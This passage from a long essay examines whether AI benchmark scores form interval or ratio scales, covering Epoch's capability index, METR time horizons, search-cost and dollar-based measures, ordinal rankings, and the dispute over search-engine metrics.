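A related possibility is that the mix of skills being measured changed. Benchmark designers choose tasks that separate the current leading models, and developers train models on the skills that current benchmarks reward. If newer benchmarks put more weight on reasoning just as reasoning models arrive, those models rise on the scale partly because of the change in what it measures. The fit would show this as both higher capability and steeper slopes. The newer benchmarks may still measure the right thing if reasoning matters more at higher levels of ability, but that is a judgement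 about what capability means and can't be derived from the scores.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is cautious about its method. In simulations of AI progress without acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, counting any change above a factor of two. The paper cites METR's time horizon as support for its finding of acceleration, since the horizon's doubling time fell from about seven months to four, a 1.75-fold speedup. But METR's measure also comes from a logistic model, and its longer tasks may separate models more sharply than its short ones, so both findings could have the same cause. WeirdML, whose slope is low, shows no acceleration in 2024.

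Analysts could refit the index with several common link functions, using only the scores that Epoch already has, and see whether the acceleration survives. The published comparison with the clipped line reports only how well each curve fits. Analysts could also score each AI model using only benchmarks older than the model, or let slopes differ between benchmarks that appeared before a model and those that appeared after it. If the acceleration vanished under another reasonable curve, it would be hard to keep believing in it. Surviving the refits would count less strongly in its favour, because each refit would still give all benchmarks the same curve shape.

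### One dimension or several

All these statistical models also assume that one number describes each test-taker. When AI model A is better at coding and AI model B is better at interpreting images, single cancellation fails, so the two have no order on a single scale and therefore no distance between them.

One number predicts a good deal. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the Rosetta Stone fit accounts for 81% of the variation on average. In 100 trials that each dropped a random set of benchmarks, the estimated pace of progress stayed mostly between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. But the fit's errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while several Claude models do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests geographical knowledge from images. Gemini models tend to do the reverse. A separate analysis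 of nearly the same scores found that two components explain most of the variation. The first resembles the general index, and the second, which its discoverer named "Claudiness", combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested the assumption on individual questions, using more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They compared six structures by how well each predicted answers it had not seen. They measured the chance that a correct answer receives a higher prediction than an incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5. A structure with a single general ability scored 0.90. Adding a separate ability for each of the six benchmarks raised the score to 0.95. Letting those separate abilities also correlate made the structure fit the observed correlations slightly better but lowered the score to 0.77, a sign that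 it was fitting noise.

The general ability is therefore real enough to be useful, but it is incomplete. Hardy and colleagues also found that, under every structure they tried, some questions remained correlated after they accounted for the abilities. Latent trait models assume that no such correlation remains. They therefore treat two questions that test the same trick as two pieces of information about ability when they are closer to one, which makes the scale less certain than its uncertainty intervals indicate.

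A single number describes the scores even less well when people are included. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. A 2026 extension of Epoch's approach, which puts several levels of human expertise on the same scale as the AI models, uses four skills instead of one and predicts left-out scores much better. But only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had scores, and without further assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of skills. The extension therefore assumes that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and that each new release in a family of AI models tends to improve on the last. Even with these assumptions, four runs in ten placed the human groups differently from the other six.

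More dimensions improve the predictions but leave more for the analyst to decide, including which combinations of scores count as a skill. Epoch takes a simpler approach and publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It scales them to match the general index, so a model that scores 160 in mathematics does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected for a model with a general index of 160. The scores can therefore be compared relative to how AI models usually perform across these fields, but the scaling does not show that a point in mathematics and a point in software engineering represent equal amounts of any common quantity.

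## The view that time, search cost or money gives a ratio scale

Some evaluators express an AI model's ability in units such as minutes or dollars, which already have a meaning outside AI testing and have a true zero. Latent trait models, by contrast, have to construct a unit of ability from the scores, and that unit depends on the curve used to construct it.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) calls this idea capability anchoring and breaks it into three steps. An analyst first estimates each task's difficulty for AI models and each model's ability, as in any latent trait model. The analyst then works out how difficulty depends on some outside measure of the tasks, such as how long they take people. Finally, the analyst converts each model's ability into an anchored ability, which is the value of the outside measure at which the model has an even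 chance of success.

### Human time

METR, a research non-profit, proposed the best-known measure of this kind in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time human experts need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gets these lengths by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. A task typically gets about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's figure instead.

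METR then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the model's horizon, the probability *p* of success follows

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

The slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a slope of 0.7, doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, so a model with a two-hour horizon solves 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. This is the Rasch equation with the logarithm of the horizon as ability and the logarithm of human time as difficulty, except that METR's main method gives each model its own slope.

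A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. AI models are typically several times as fast on tasks they complete. A model with this horizon may also have a chance of success far from 50% on a particular two-hour task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time therefore leaves out much of what makes a particular task hard for a particular model. Nguyen and Fithian find the same thing across the data. They report that 83% of the sets of repeated runs are all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the chance of success depended only on human time and the model's ability.

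METR warns against reading the time horizon as a measure of work in general. The people it times are new to each task, like a freelancer or a new hire, and someone who knows the project would be faster. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), an essay on why AI ability has no good vertical axis, mentions that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as contractors on tasks taken from METR's code. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that the sample of people METR timed is very small and biased.

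### Minutes or doublings

The table shows how METR's estimates have grown. The first four are rounded figures from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the last two are from Lewis.

| AI model | 50% horizon | Minutes added since the row above | Doublings since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | | |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| o1 | 40 minutes | 36 | 3.3 |
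| GPT-5 | 3 hours | 140 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 293 minutes | 113 | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 minutes | 426 | 1.3 |

Lewis argues against treating the horizon as an amount of ability. If ability were proportional to the horizon, the gain between two consecutive versions of Claude Opus would be nearly one and a half times as large as all the progress from the earliest computers to the first of those versions, which Lewis thinks is plainly wrong.

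Lee admits that the example favours his argument. He reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the step could have been almost nothing or more than twelve times all earlier progress. But the argument does not depend on this pair of models, because any quantity that doubles gains as much as its previous total. If ability is proportional to time horizon, each doubling, which has recently taken months, adds as much ability as the whole history of computing before it.

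The ratio between two models' horizons also depends on the success rate chosen. Opus 4.6 has 2.5 times the horizon of Opus 4.5 at 50% success but only about 1.4 times at 80%. The two ratios would agree if both models' fitted curves had the same slope. Lewis describes another problem with separate slopes. Editing the data so that Opus 4.6 passes every short task it had failed lowers its horizon by about 25%, because the extra successes make its curve steeper and the curve then crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Since a model's horizon can fall when the model does better, horizons do not even rank models reliably. Nguyen and Fithian use a version with one slope for all models, which would largely prevent this and also predicts held-out results better on nearly every criterion they tried.

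Lewis attributes the exponential growth of horizons to the way people's completion times increase with difficulty. Suppose that a person of ability *a* needs 10^(*d* − *a*) minutes for a task of difficulty *d*. Each further unit of difficulty then makes the task take ten times as long. If the difficulty of the tasks AI models can handle rises by the same amount each year, their horizons will grow exponentially even though their ability grows linearly. Lewis cites psychological research in which people's completion times vary by factors rather than fixed amounts, and common statistical models that make time exponential in difficulty minus ability. He also notes that each extra 6% of METR's tasks solved corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon, so a graph of the percentage solved looks much like METR's graph of horizons on a logarithmic axis. This similarity is weaker evidence because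 it partly reflects how METR spaced the lengths of its tasks.

The usefulness of AI models at work has not closely followed their time horizons. A defender of the horizon can accept the earlier objections and reply that time is still what matters for work. Employers pay by the hour, so a model that can take on jobs twice as long might reasonably count as twice as useful, whatever this says about its intelligence. Lewis grants that this helps a little. But while horizons rose from about one hour to about five, the effect of AI on programmers' speed in METR's studies went from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speedup, with many caveats. The gain from a longer horizon also depends on how much paid work consists of tasks of that length. If most of a firm's tasks take under an hour, the firm gains little when the horizon grows from four hours to eight.

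### Whether equal multiples are equal steps

Most people who use METR's graph read it on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling of task length covers the same distance. They don't have to assume that ability is proportional to minutes, but they still have to assume that each doubling is an equal step in difficulty.

Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that could only rise. The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve beat the straight line on all twelve measures of predictive accuracy, mostly because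 it predicted the results of models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes better.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimate each model's ability without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these estimates nearly coincide with the points on METR's logarithmic graph, and they match it more closely than the pair's improved horizons do. So the graph may accurately represent ability as the Rasch model defines it, even where its values in minutes are wrong. In that case, its intervals have the same standing as those of any latent trait scale, and human time mainly labels the axis.

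Errors in the human times are harmful only if they differ between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. On a ratio scale this is a change of unit, so it does not affect the doubling time. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that would be worse. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks look shorter than they should, which distorts the ratios as well.

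Time horizon estimates are least certain for the newest models. METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its task set has too few tasks that long. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, the new estimates for 14 models generally stayed within the earlier intervals. But as models solve more of the set, choices in the analysis affect the estimates more. A correction that METR (2026) described in March cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

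*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, finds continued exponential growth in some abilities. It adds tasks estimated to take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also adds tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Longer tasks extend the axis, but Nguyen and Fithian point out that the straight-line relation may not continue there. The curve could have another flat stretch or a steep one.

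### Search cost

*Artificiality's First Exam*, by José Hernández-Orallo, takes its unit from the theory of search. In its test, C-test ONE, models continue sequences. The difficulty of a sequence is the amount of search needed to find the rule behind it, so it does not depend on how well people or other AI models do.

The computer scientist Leonid Levin described a universal method for such searches, which tries all programs and gives shorter ones more running time. If a program of ℓ bits produces the answer in τ steps, the method finds the answer within about 2^ℓ × τ steps. The base-2 logarithm of 2^ℓ × τ is ℓ + log₂ τ, and the smallest value of this sum over all programs that produce the answer is the answer's Levin complexity.

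In C-test ONE a language model, the reference machine, takes the place of the computer, and hints in plain English take the place of programs. Let *x* be the visible part of a sequence and *y* its continuation. The difficulty is

*Kt*(*y* | *x*) = the minimum of *c*(*p* | *x*) + log₂ τ

over all hints *p* that lead the reference machine from *x* to *y*. Here τ is the number of tokens (word fragments) the machine uses in working out the answer. The cost *c*(*p* | *x*) is −log₂ of the probability the machine gives to the words of the hint after seeing *x*. An unsurprising hint is cheap, and if the machine continues the sequence without any hint, *c* is zero.

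Items go through four stages before any examinee sees them:

- A composer, which is a mid-sized language model, invents a rule.
- A verifier runs the rule several times to confirm that it always gives the same sequence.
- The pipeline shows more and more terms until no rival rule of similar cost would continue the sequence differently.
- The reference machine tries out hints, and the cheapest one that works sets the difficulty.

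The rule that generates an item also gives its answer, so nobody has to solve the item from scratch. A small model can therefore certify items that much stronger models fail.

One sequence alternates between Michelin star levels, basic tastes and days of the week, and its first 13 terms include only four tastes. Without a hint, the reference machine Qwen3-14B went back to "sweet" where "umami" belonged. The hint "basic tastes" did not help, but "5 basic tastes" did. That hint takes 31.6 bits and the 1,184 tokens of reasoning add 10.2, so the difficulty is 41.8 bits. This is an upper bound, because a hint of fewer bits that the pipeline never tried might also have worked. Twelve AI models then had three attempts each, and 14 of the 36 attempts were right. A common mistake was to answer "sweet", as Qwen3-14B had.

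Of 151 sequences, 51 passed every stage with Qwen3-14B as the reference machine. For these 51, the rank correlation between difficulty and the twelve models' success was −0.79. A model's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted success rate is 50%, and for the ten models with an Epoch Capabilities Index, the rank correlation between ability and the index was +0.76. Difficulty in bits therefore orders sequences and models sensibly, but much simpler measures do nearly as well. The number of characters in the composer's original rule has a correlation of −0.68 with success, and so does the number of bits needed to encode the visible terms. With only 51 items, the difference between the visible-terms correlation and −0.79 could be chance.

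### The proportionality check

On a ratio scale, abilities under different reference machines should be proportional. Hernández-Orallo tested this by repeating the analysis with Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning as reference machines and fitting a line between each pair of ability scales. The correlations were at least 0.985. The offsets were +7, +1 and −3 bits, all compatible with zero, and forcing the lines through the origin barely changed the fit. Abilities under Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those under Qwen3-14B, because the weaker machine needs more bits to describe the same items.

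This is a better test than most proposed AI scales have been given, because an offset could have appeared, but its power is limited. Two of the twelve examinees are very small models with abilities near zero under every machine, and they keep the lines close to the origin. Without them, the offsets are still compatible with zero, but the intervals are wider. The fitting procedure also adds artificial successes at zero bits, although leaving these out changes no ability by more than 6 bits.

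The zero is partly a matter of convention, because the time term counts tokens and could just as reasonably count arithmetic operations. A model with 14 billion parameters performs roughly 28 billion operations per token, so counting operations would add about 35 bits to every item. GPT-5.6 Sol's ability would rise from about 160 bits to 195 and Claude Haiku 4.5's from about 87 to 122, so the ratio between them would fall from 1.8 to 1.6.

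Comparing Qwen3-14B with Phi-4-reasoning can't reveal such a shift, because the abilities under these two machines are about equal and would remain so if 35 were added to both. The comparison with Qwen3-8B could reveal it, because the factor of 1.46 would turn the shift into an offset of about 16 bits. The evidence for a true zero therefore comes mainly from the weakest reference machine, which certified only 32 items. Dropping the time term would remove the problem and hardly affect the results, since the correlation with success is −0.78 without it.

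A bigger gap is that proportionality does not determine the spacing of the scale. If abilities under one machine are 1.46 times those under another, their squares are also proportional, with a factor of 2.13, so squared bits would pass the check as well as bits do. The reason to prefer bits is that, in the theory of search, each further bit doubles the effort.

The same theory makes it unclear what "twice as able" would mean. Measured in bits, GPT-5.6 Sol has 1.8 times the ability of Claude Haiku 4.5, but the difference of 73 bits corresponds to about 10²² times as much search. METR reports the time itself, which treats effort as the amount of ability, while C-test ONE reports the logarithm of a search time, which treats the logarithm of effort as the amount. Neither model carries out Levin's search, so the number of steps does not describe computation that either one performs.

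### A zero defined in words

ADeLe, a method that Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, defines a zero point without using a unit such as time or money. A language model rates each test item using rubrics that describe levels of demand for abilities such as reasoning or specialist knowledge. An item at level 0 makes no demand on the ability. A model's ability is the demand level at which it succeeds about half the time.

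The zero on this scale has a clear meaning that doesn't depend on which models took the test, but the steps above it need not be equal, because their spacing comes from the descriptions of the levels. Renumbering levels 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 4 and 9 would preserve both the zero and the order. To say that level 4 is twice level 2, an evaluator needs a further observation that relates the steps to one another.

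### Money

People can add up dollars across different kinds of work, which they can't do with minutes of task length. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, METR's attempt to use dollars. It is the budget at which an AI model and human experts each achieve the same improvement. The AI model is cheaper below that budget, and people are cheaper above it.

METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about 16 hours on each 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. Six AI models, each allowed up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. METR calls the estimate of human cost very uncertain. The horizons depend just as much on the hourly rate. At $75 an hour, human work would cost half as much, and every horizon above zero would shrink even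 though the AI models had not changed.

A total in money depends on prices, and prices change. Economists call this the index-number problem. For example, two imaginary AI models might both do coding and legal jobs. A coding job stays at $100, while the price of a legal job falls from $200 to $50.

| | Coding jobs a day | Legal jobs a day | Value at first prices | Value at later prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
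| Model A | 10 | 2 | $1,400 | $1,100 |
| Model B | 6 | 6 | $1,800 | $900 |

B is worth 29% more than A at first and 18% less later, though neither's abilities have changed. AI makes this problem worse because a job tends to get cheaper once AI models can do it well. A model's output can lose value just because other models have become able to do the same work.

Lewis still considers money the least bad summary. The amount customers will pay for an upgrade shows how much it is worth to them, which is what matters for many decisions, but not how much more capable the upgrade is.

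### Borrowed units and ability

Time is on a ratio scale because durations add, as weights do in one pan of a balance. Task difficulty does not add in this way, so addition cannot give it a ratio scale. Under METR's definition of a task, solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems in a row is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task.

Success rates can't show that ability is proportional to task length. In METR's equation, squaring every horizon and every task length and halving the slope leaves all the predictions the same. The data therefore fit a scale on which Opus 4.6 scores 6 times as high as Opus 4.5 just as well as one on which it scores 2.5 times as high. The ratio is 2.5 only because METR reports minutes instead of squared minutes. It is meaningful to say that Opus 4.6 can do tasks 2.5 times as long as Opus 4.5 can, at 50% success, but calling it 2.5 times as able requires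 the extra assumption of proportionality.

Search cost has better prospects here, because the sizes of hints add. Two hints together take as many bits as the first, plus the bits needed for the second given the first. Evaluators could test the spacing of the scale by interleaving two unrelated sequences that each need a 40-bit hint and checking whether the result is about as hard for models as a single sequence that needs an 80-bit hint. If the squares of the bit counts added instead, the combined sequence would be only about as hard as one that needs a 57-bit hint.

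## The view that scores establish only an order

Measuring ability in log-odds, minutes or bits requires an assumption about how far apart two levels of ability are. People who think that scores establish only an order decline to make such an assumption. They accept that one AI model may be better at mathematics than another, but deny that test scores can show how much better.

### Two links from score to property

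People infer a model's mathematical ability from its score on one mathematics test in two steps. They first take the score as a sign of how well the model answers questions of that kind. They then take answering such questions well as a sign of mathematical ability, which also includes skills that exams leave out, such as finding a problem worth solving.

Both steps preserve order fairly well. If a higher score always goes with better question-answering, and better question-answering always goes with more ability, then the model with the higher score is more able, even if equal differences in score don't correspond to equal differences in ability. Noise makes the order less reliable, but only gradually. Suppose each link has a correlation of 0.8, the score reflects ability only through question-answering, and all three quantities follow normal distributions. The correlation between score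 and ability is then 0.64, and the more able of two randomly chosen models has the higher score 72% of the time.

Claims about the size of a gap between scores require an almost lawlike relation between the scores and what they measure. The numbers from 1 to 10 have a correlation of 0.97 with their squares, yet the top two squares are 19 apart and the bottom two are 3 apart. Most test designers would be delighted with a correlation of 0.97, but it allows one step to be about six times as large as another that looks equal.

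Some measurements do meet this standard. A runner who takes twice as long over 100 metres ran at half the speed. A footballer's sprint speed is just as exact, and faster players may be better on average, but nobody would conclude that a player who is 10% faster is 10% better at football, because speed is only loosely related to footballing ability. Better statistical models of test scores can estimate more accurately what a test directly measures, but they can't make that quantity more closely related to the broader ability.

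The argument slightly overstates how reliable the order is. Even if two links each have a correlation of 0.6, the overall correlation can be as low as −0.28. This could happen if developers raised scores by drilling their models on exam-style questions in a way that made them worse at everything else.

A defender of the view can also concede that people sometimes know the order of gaps. Most people would say that Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and that the second gap is much larger. Knowing the order of gaps can settle questions about averages. In the earlier example, model A scored 0.10 and 0.60, and model B scored 0.30 twice. A has the higher average if both tests share a scale and the step from 0.30 to 0.60 is larger, by any amount, than the step from 0.10 to 0.30.

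### The dispute over search results

The most thorough debate in computing about whether scores have equal intervals concerns search engines. Researchers test a search engine by giving it queries and marking each result as relevant or irrelevant. One common score, the reciprocal rank, is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. A list scores 1 if that result comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and 0 if no result is relevant. Norbert Fuhr objected in 2017 that this makes the drop from first place to second as large as the drop from second place to no relevant result.

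Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021), in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, give an example in which the spacing decides which system wins.

| | First relevant result, query 1 | First relevant result, query 2 | Mean reciprocal rank | Mean position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1st | 4th | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| System B | 2nd | 2nd | 0.5 | 2 |

One system can have the better mean reciprocal rank while another has the better mean position. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, or 0 if there is none. Ferrante and colleagues hold that the possible values on an interval scale must be equally spaced. Precision, the share of results that are relevant, meets this requirement. Reciprocal rank and several other popular scores do not, so in their view nobody should average them. They propose sorting all the values a score can take and spacing them evenly.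 For lists of three results, the possible reciprocal ranks of 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, replies that uneven steps are legitimate if they match something real. The four grades of professor at a university are only an order, but if the university pays them $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week, the provost can still average the salaries. Moffat then imagines a search company whose surveys find that users would pay 1 cent for a list with a relevant result in first place, half a cent if it is second, and a third of a cent if it is third. For that company, the mean reciprocal rank is the expected income per query. An evenly spaced scale would use the position itself, so a fall from 99th place to 100th would count as much as a fall from first to second. Moffat doubts that any user sees those two falls as equal.

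Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022) say in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* that having a reason for the numbers doesn't give them the properties of a scale. They rely on a theorem about ordered gaps. Suppose people can put all the gaps between objects in order, and can always find an object within a larger gap that marks off a given smaller gap, starting from either end. Under some further conditions, numbers can then be assigned whose differences match the order of the gaps, with only the zero and the unit left to choose. The requirement that such objects exist is called solvability, and Ferrante and colleagues read it as requiring equally spaced values.

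Moffat (2023), in *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data*, tests this reading with a quiz. Eight professors on the four salaries above earn a total of $6,500 a week, and Moffat asks whether their average salary is $812.50. He reports that Ferro replied by email that, if no other salary levels exist, the answer is no because the four levels do not come from an interval scale.

That answer is hard to accept because a scale can exist without solvability, which ensures that there are enough objects for the order of the gaps to determine the numbers. A shop that owns only three weights, of 1, 2 and 5 kilograms, still weighs things on a ratio scale. An interval scale requires equal differences to mean the same thing wherever they occur, even if some values never occur.

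Moffat's position is weak where it links scores to usefulness. The survey is imaginary, and without a real one, reciprocal rank is just one of endless ways to give higher numbers to earlier hits. Moffat reasonably says that researchers must argue for the score they choose, but then the claim that system A serves users better is only as strong as that argument. Moffat also infers that reciprocal rank is a ratio scale because it has a true zero, a useless list. But squared reciprocal rank has the same zero and gives different ratios, so the zero alone can't show that either score's ratios measure usefulness.

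Spacing the scores evenly doesn't supply the missing evidence either, because it makes the gaps between scores equal without making the differences in usefulness equal. It can also make the choice of the better system depend on where researchers cut off the list. Suppose one system puts a relevant result first for one query and finds nothing in the top ten for another, while a rival has its first relevant result in fourth place both times. With lists of five, the evenly spaced scores average 0.5 for the first system and 0.4 for the rival, but with lists of ten, they average 0.5 and 0.7.

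Researchers could make progress by asking users to compare the sizes of gaps in quality, such as whether they would mind more if the first relevant result fell from first place to second or from second to third. Moffat cites experiments in which people judged which of two result pages was better. Those experiments can test whether a score puts pages in the right order, but not whether it spaces them correctly.

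Ferrante and colleagues measured how much the spacing matters, using three public test collections with 50 topics each and between 72 and 129 search systems. They ranked the systems by mean reciprocal rank and again by its evenly spaced version. On the oldest collection, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.92 for lists of five results and 0.73 for lists of thirty, so about 4% and 13% of pairs of systems switched order, ignoring ties. Across all the scores and significance tests they tried, evenly spacing the scores also changed an average of 25% of the verdicts on whether two systems differed significantly.

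Other scores were less sensitive to spacing. Rank-biased precision multiplies the weight of a relevant result by a fixed fraction for each place it falls down the list. Fractions of 0.3 and 0.5 put result lists in the same order but space them differently, and only about 2% of pairs of systems changed places between the two. These experiments show that conclusions depend on spacing, and that the size of the effect varies with how uneven the spacing is. Because a changed conclusion corrects an error only if the even spacing is the true one, the experiments do not show how often published conclusions are wrong.

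In November 2022, the organizers of a European search conference asked senior reviewers to check papers against guidelines that said averaging requires an interval scale and that reciprocal rank, a standard search score, is hard to interpret as an interval scale. *An Intrinsic Framework of Information Retrieval Evaluation Measures* (2023) concludes that researchers should not use the mean of average precision, another standard search score.

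### What order alone allows

An evaluator who thinks scores establish only an order can still use medians. Ferrante and colleagues compare two wineries that each made five wines, grading each wine by the maximum sugar its class allows. The limits are 6, 6, 12, 17 and 32 grams per litre for the first winery and 3, 3, 3, 12 and 50 for the second. The first winery has the higher mean, 14.6 against 14.2. Squaring the numbers preserves their order but gives the second winery the higher mean. The first winery has the higher median both before and after squaring.

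However, medians are reliable only when all the scores are on the same scale, and scores from different AI tests usually aren't. Suppose model A scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on three tests, and model B scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. A has the higher median, 0.5 against 0.4. If the third test had used harder questions, on which A scored 0.10 and B scored 0.05, A would still have won the same two tests, but B would have had the higher median, 0.4 against 0.3.

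Counting wins avoids this problem because it uses only the order within each test. The simplest rule is pairwise majority, which ranks one model above another if it does better on more of the metrics. *Beyond Arrow* applies this rule to the formal logic questions in MMLU, a benchmark of 57 academic subjects, with accuracy, response time and response length as metrics. Shorter times and responses count as better.

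| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 (1st) | 0.49 (3rd) | 1.17 (2nd) |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 (2nd) | 0.32 (1st) | 2.00 (3rd) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 (3rd) | 0.41 (2nd) | 1.00 (1st) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. These comparisons form a cycle, so none of the three models is best. Such cycles appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects in a search through accuracy and efficiency metrics. Cycles may be less common than this figure suggests, because a subject counts if any one of the 1,771 possible trios of the 23 models has a cycle.

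Averaging each model's ranks cannot produce a cycle, and in the table it gives a three-way tie. But it makes the order of two models depend on which others are in the comparison. *Beyond Arrow* ranked 15 models on high-school world history by their average rank on the same three metrics. Claude-3-Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved GPT-3.5 up to fourth and Claude-3-Opus down to fifth. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of those two, only Claude-3-Opus dropped a place on time. Adding models caused such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. Ranking models by mean win rate, the average share of other models that each one beats, has the same defect because it always gives the same order as average ranks.

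The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining rankings can avoid every such problem. Suppose there are at least three models and two metrics, and a rule must turn every possible set of rankings into one consistent ranking. Suppose also that the rule ranks one model above another whenever every metric does, and that it compares two models using only how the metrics rank those two. Such a rule must follow a single metric, ranking one model above another whenever that metric does, regardless of the other metrics.

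The theorem covers every possible set of rankings, but real metrics may produce only sets that can be combined consistently. *Beyond Arrow* checks, among other patterns, whether the models can be placed in a line so that each metric ranks one model first and the others progressively lower in either direction from it. Among any three models, the middle one is then never last. In the table above, each model is last on one metric, which is why the majority preferences form a cycle. When the pattern holds, pairwise majority gives a consistent ranking, and adding a model cannot reverse the order of two others. The pattern held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics examined, or 41%. An evaluator can run this check before choosing a rule.

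Accuracy, seconds and bytes are all ratio scales, so the difficulty here is the lack of an exchange rate between them. An evaluator who can say how many seconds a point of accuracy is worth can add up the metrics and avoid both paradoxes. A similar problem arises even when two metrics count the same thing. If search systems return equally long lists for a topic, precision and recall (the share of all relevant documents that the system found) rank them identically, because both divide the number of relevant results by a constant. But recall's constant changes from topic to topic, and Ferrante and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.86 between the rankings of systems by mean precision and by mean recall on one collection.

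### Ratings by judges

In many AI evaluations, people or language models rate answers on a scale such as 1 to 5. On their own, these ratings establish only an order, because the step from 2 to 3 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) cites a survey in which 31 of 38 papers interpreted such scales as having equal intervals and only one justified doing so. It also proves that, of two systems, the one with the higher average rating can be the one people prefer less.

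For example, suppose system X always gets a 3, while system Y gets a 2 half the time and a 5 half the time. Y has the higher average score, 3.5 against 3. But if a 2 means that an answer is unusable, a 3 that it is usable and a 5 that it is excellent, going from 2 to 3 may matter more to the user than going from 3 to 5. In that case, X is better for the user on average.

It is much less clear how often such reversals happen in AI evaluation. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* bases its warning about them on earlier work by the psychologists Torrin Liddell and John Kruschke and does not test it on its own data. The paper does find a rank correlation of only 0.80 between corrected and uncorrected rankings of models on MT-Bench, a test that uses GPT-4 as the judge. However, it corrected for the judge's biases, such as favouring longer answers and models from its own developer,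 not for unequal steps. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), which argues for ordinal methods in human-computer interaction research, also relies on Liddell and Kruschke for the claim that averaging ratings does not create equal intervals.

In a counterexample from the evaluation of automatic summaries, *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) compared average ratings with average ranks for coherence and repetition and found that the two methods ordered the systems compatibly. This is only mildly reassuring, because both methods struggled to separate the systems on repetition, where most summaries received the top rating of 7, and averaging ranks itself assumes that each place in the ranking is equally far from the next.

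The usual remedy is ordinal regression, which estimates the thresholds on an underlying scale of quality at which a judge moves from one rating to the next. It avoids the arbitrary assumption that these thresholds are equally spaced, but it still has to assume a shape for the underlying distribution, much as latent trait models assume a link function.

### Football numbers

A long tradition in statistics denies that scale types should restrict calculation at all. Its best-known text is a parable that the psychometrician Frederic Lord published in 1953. A machine sells numbers for football shirts, and one team complains that its numbers are too low. Stevens's rules forbid averaging shirt numbers, but a statistician does it anyway. When someone protests, he answers that "the numbers don't remember where they came from". He finds that the team's numbers are too low to be due to chance.

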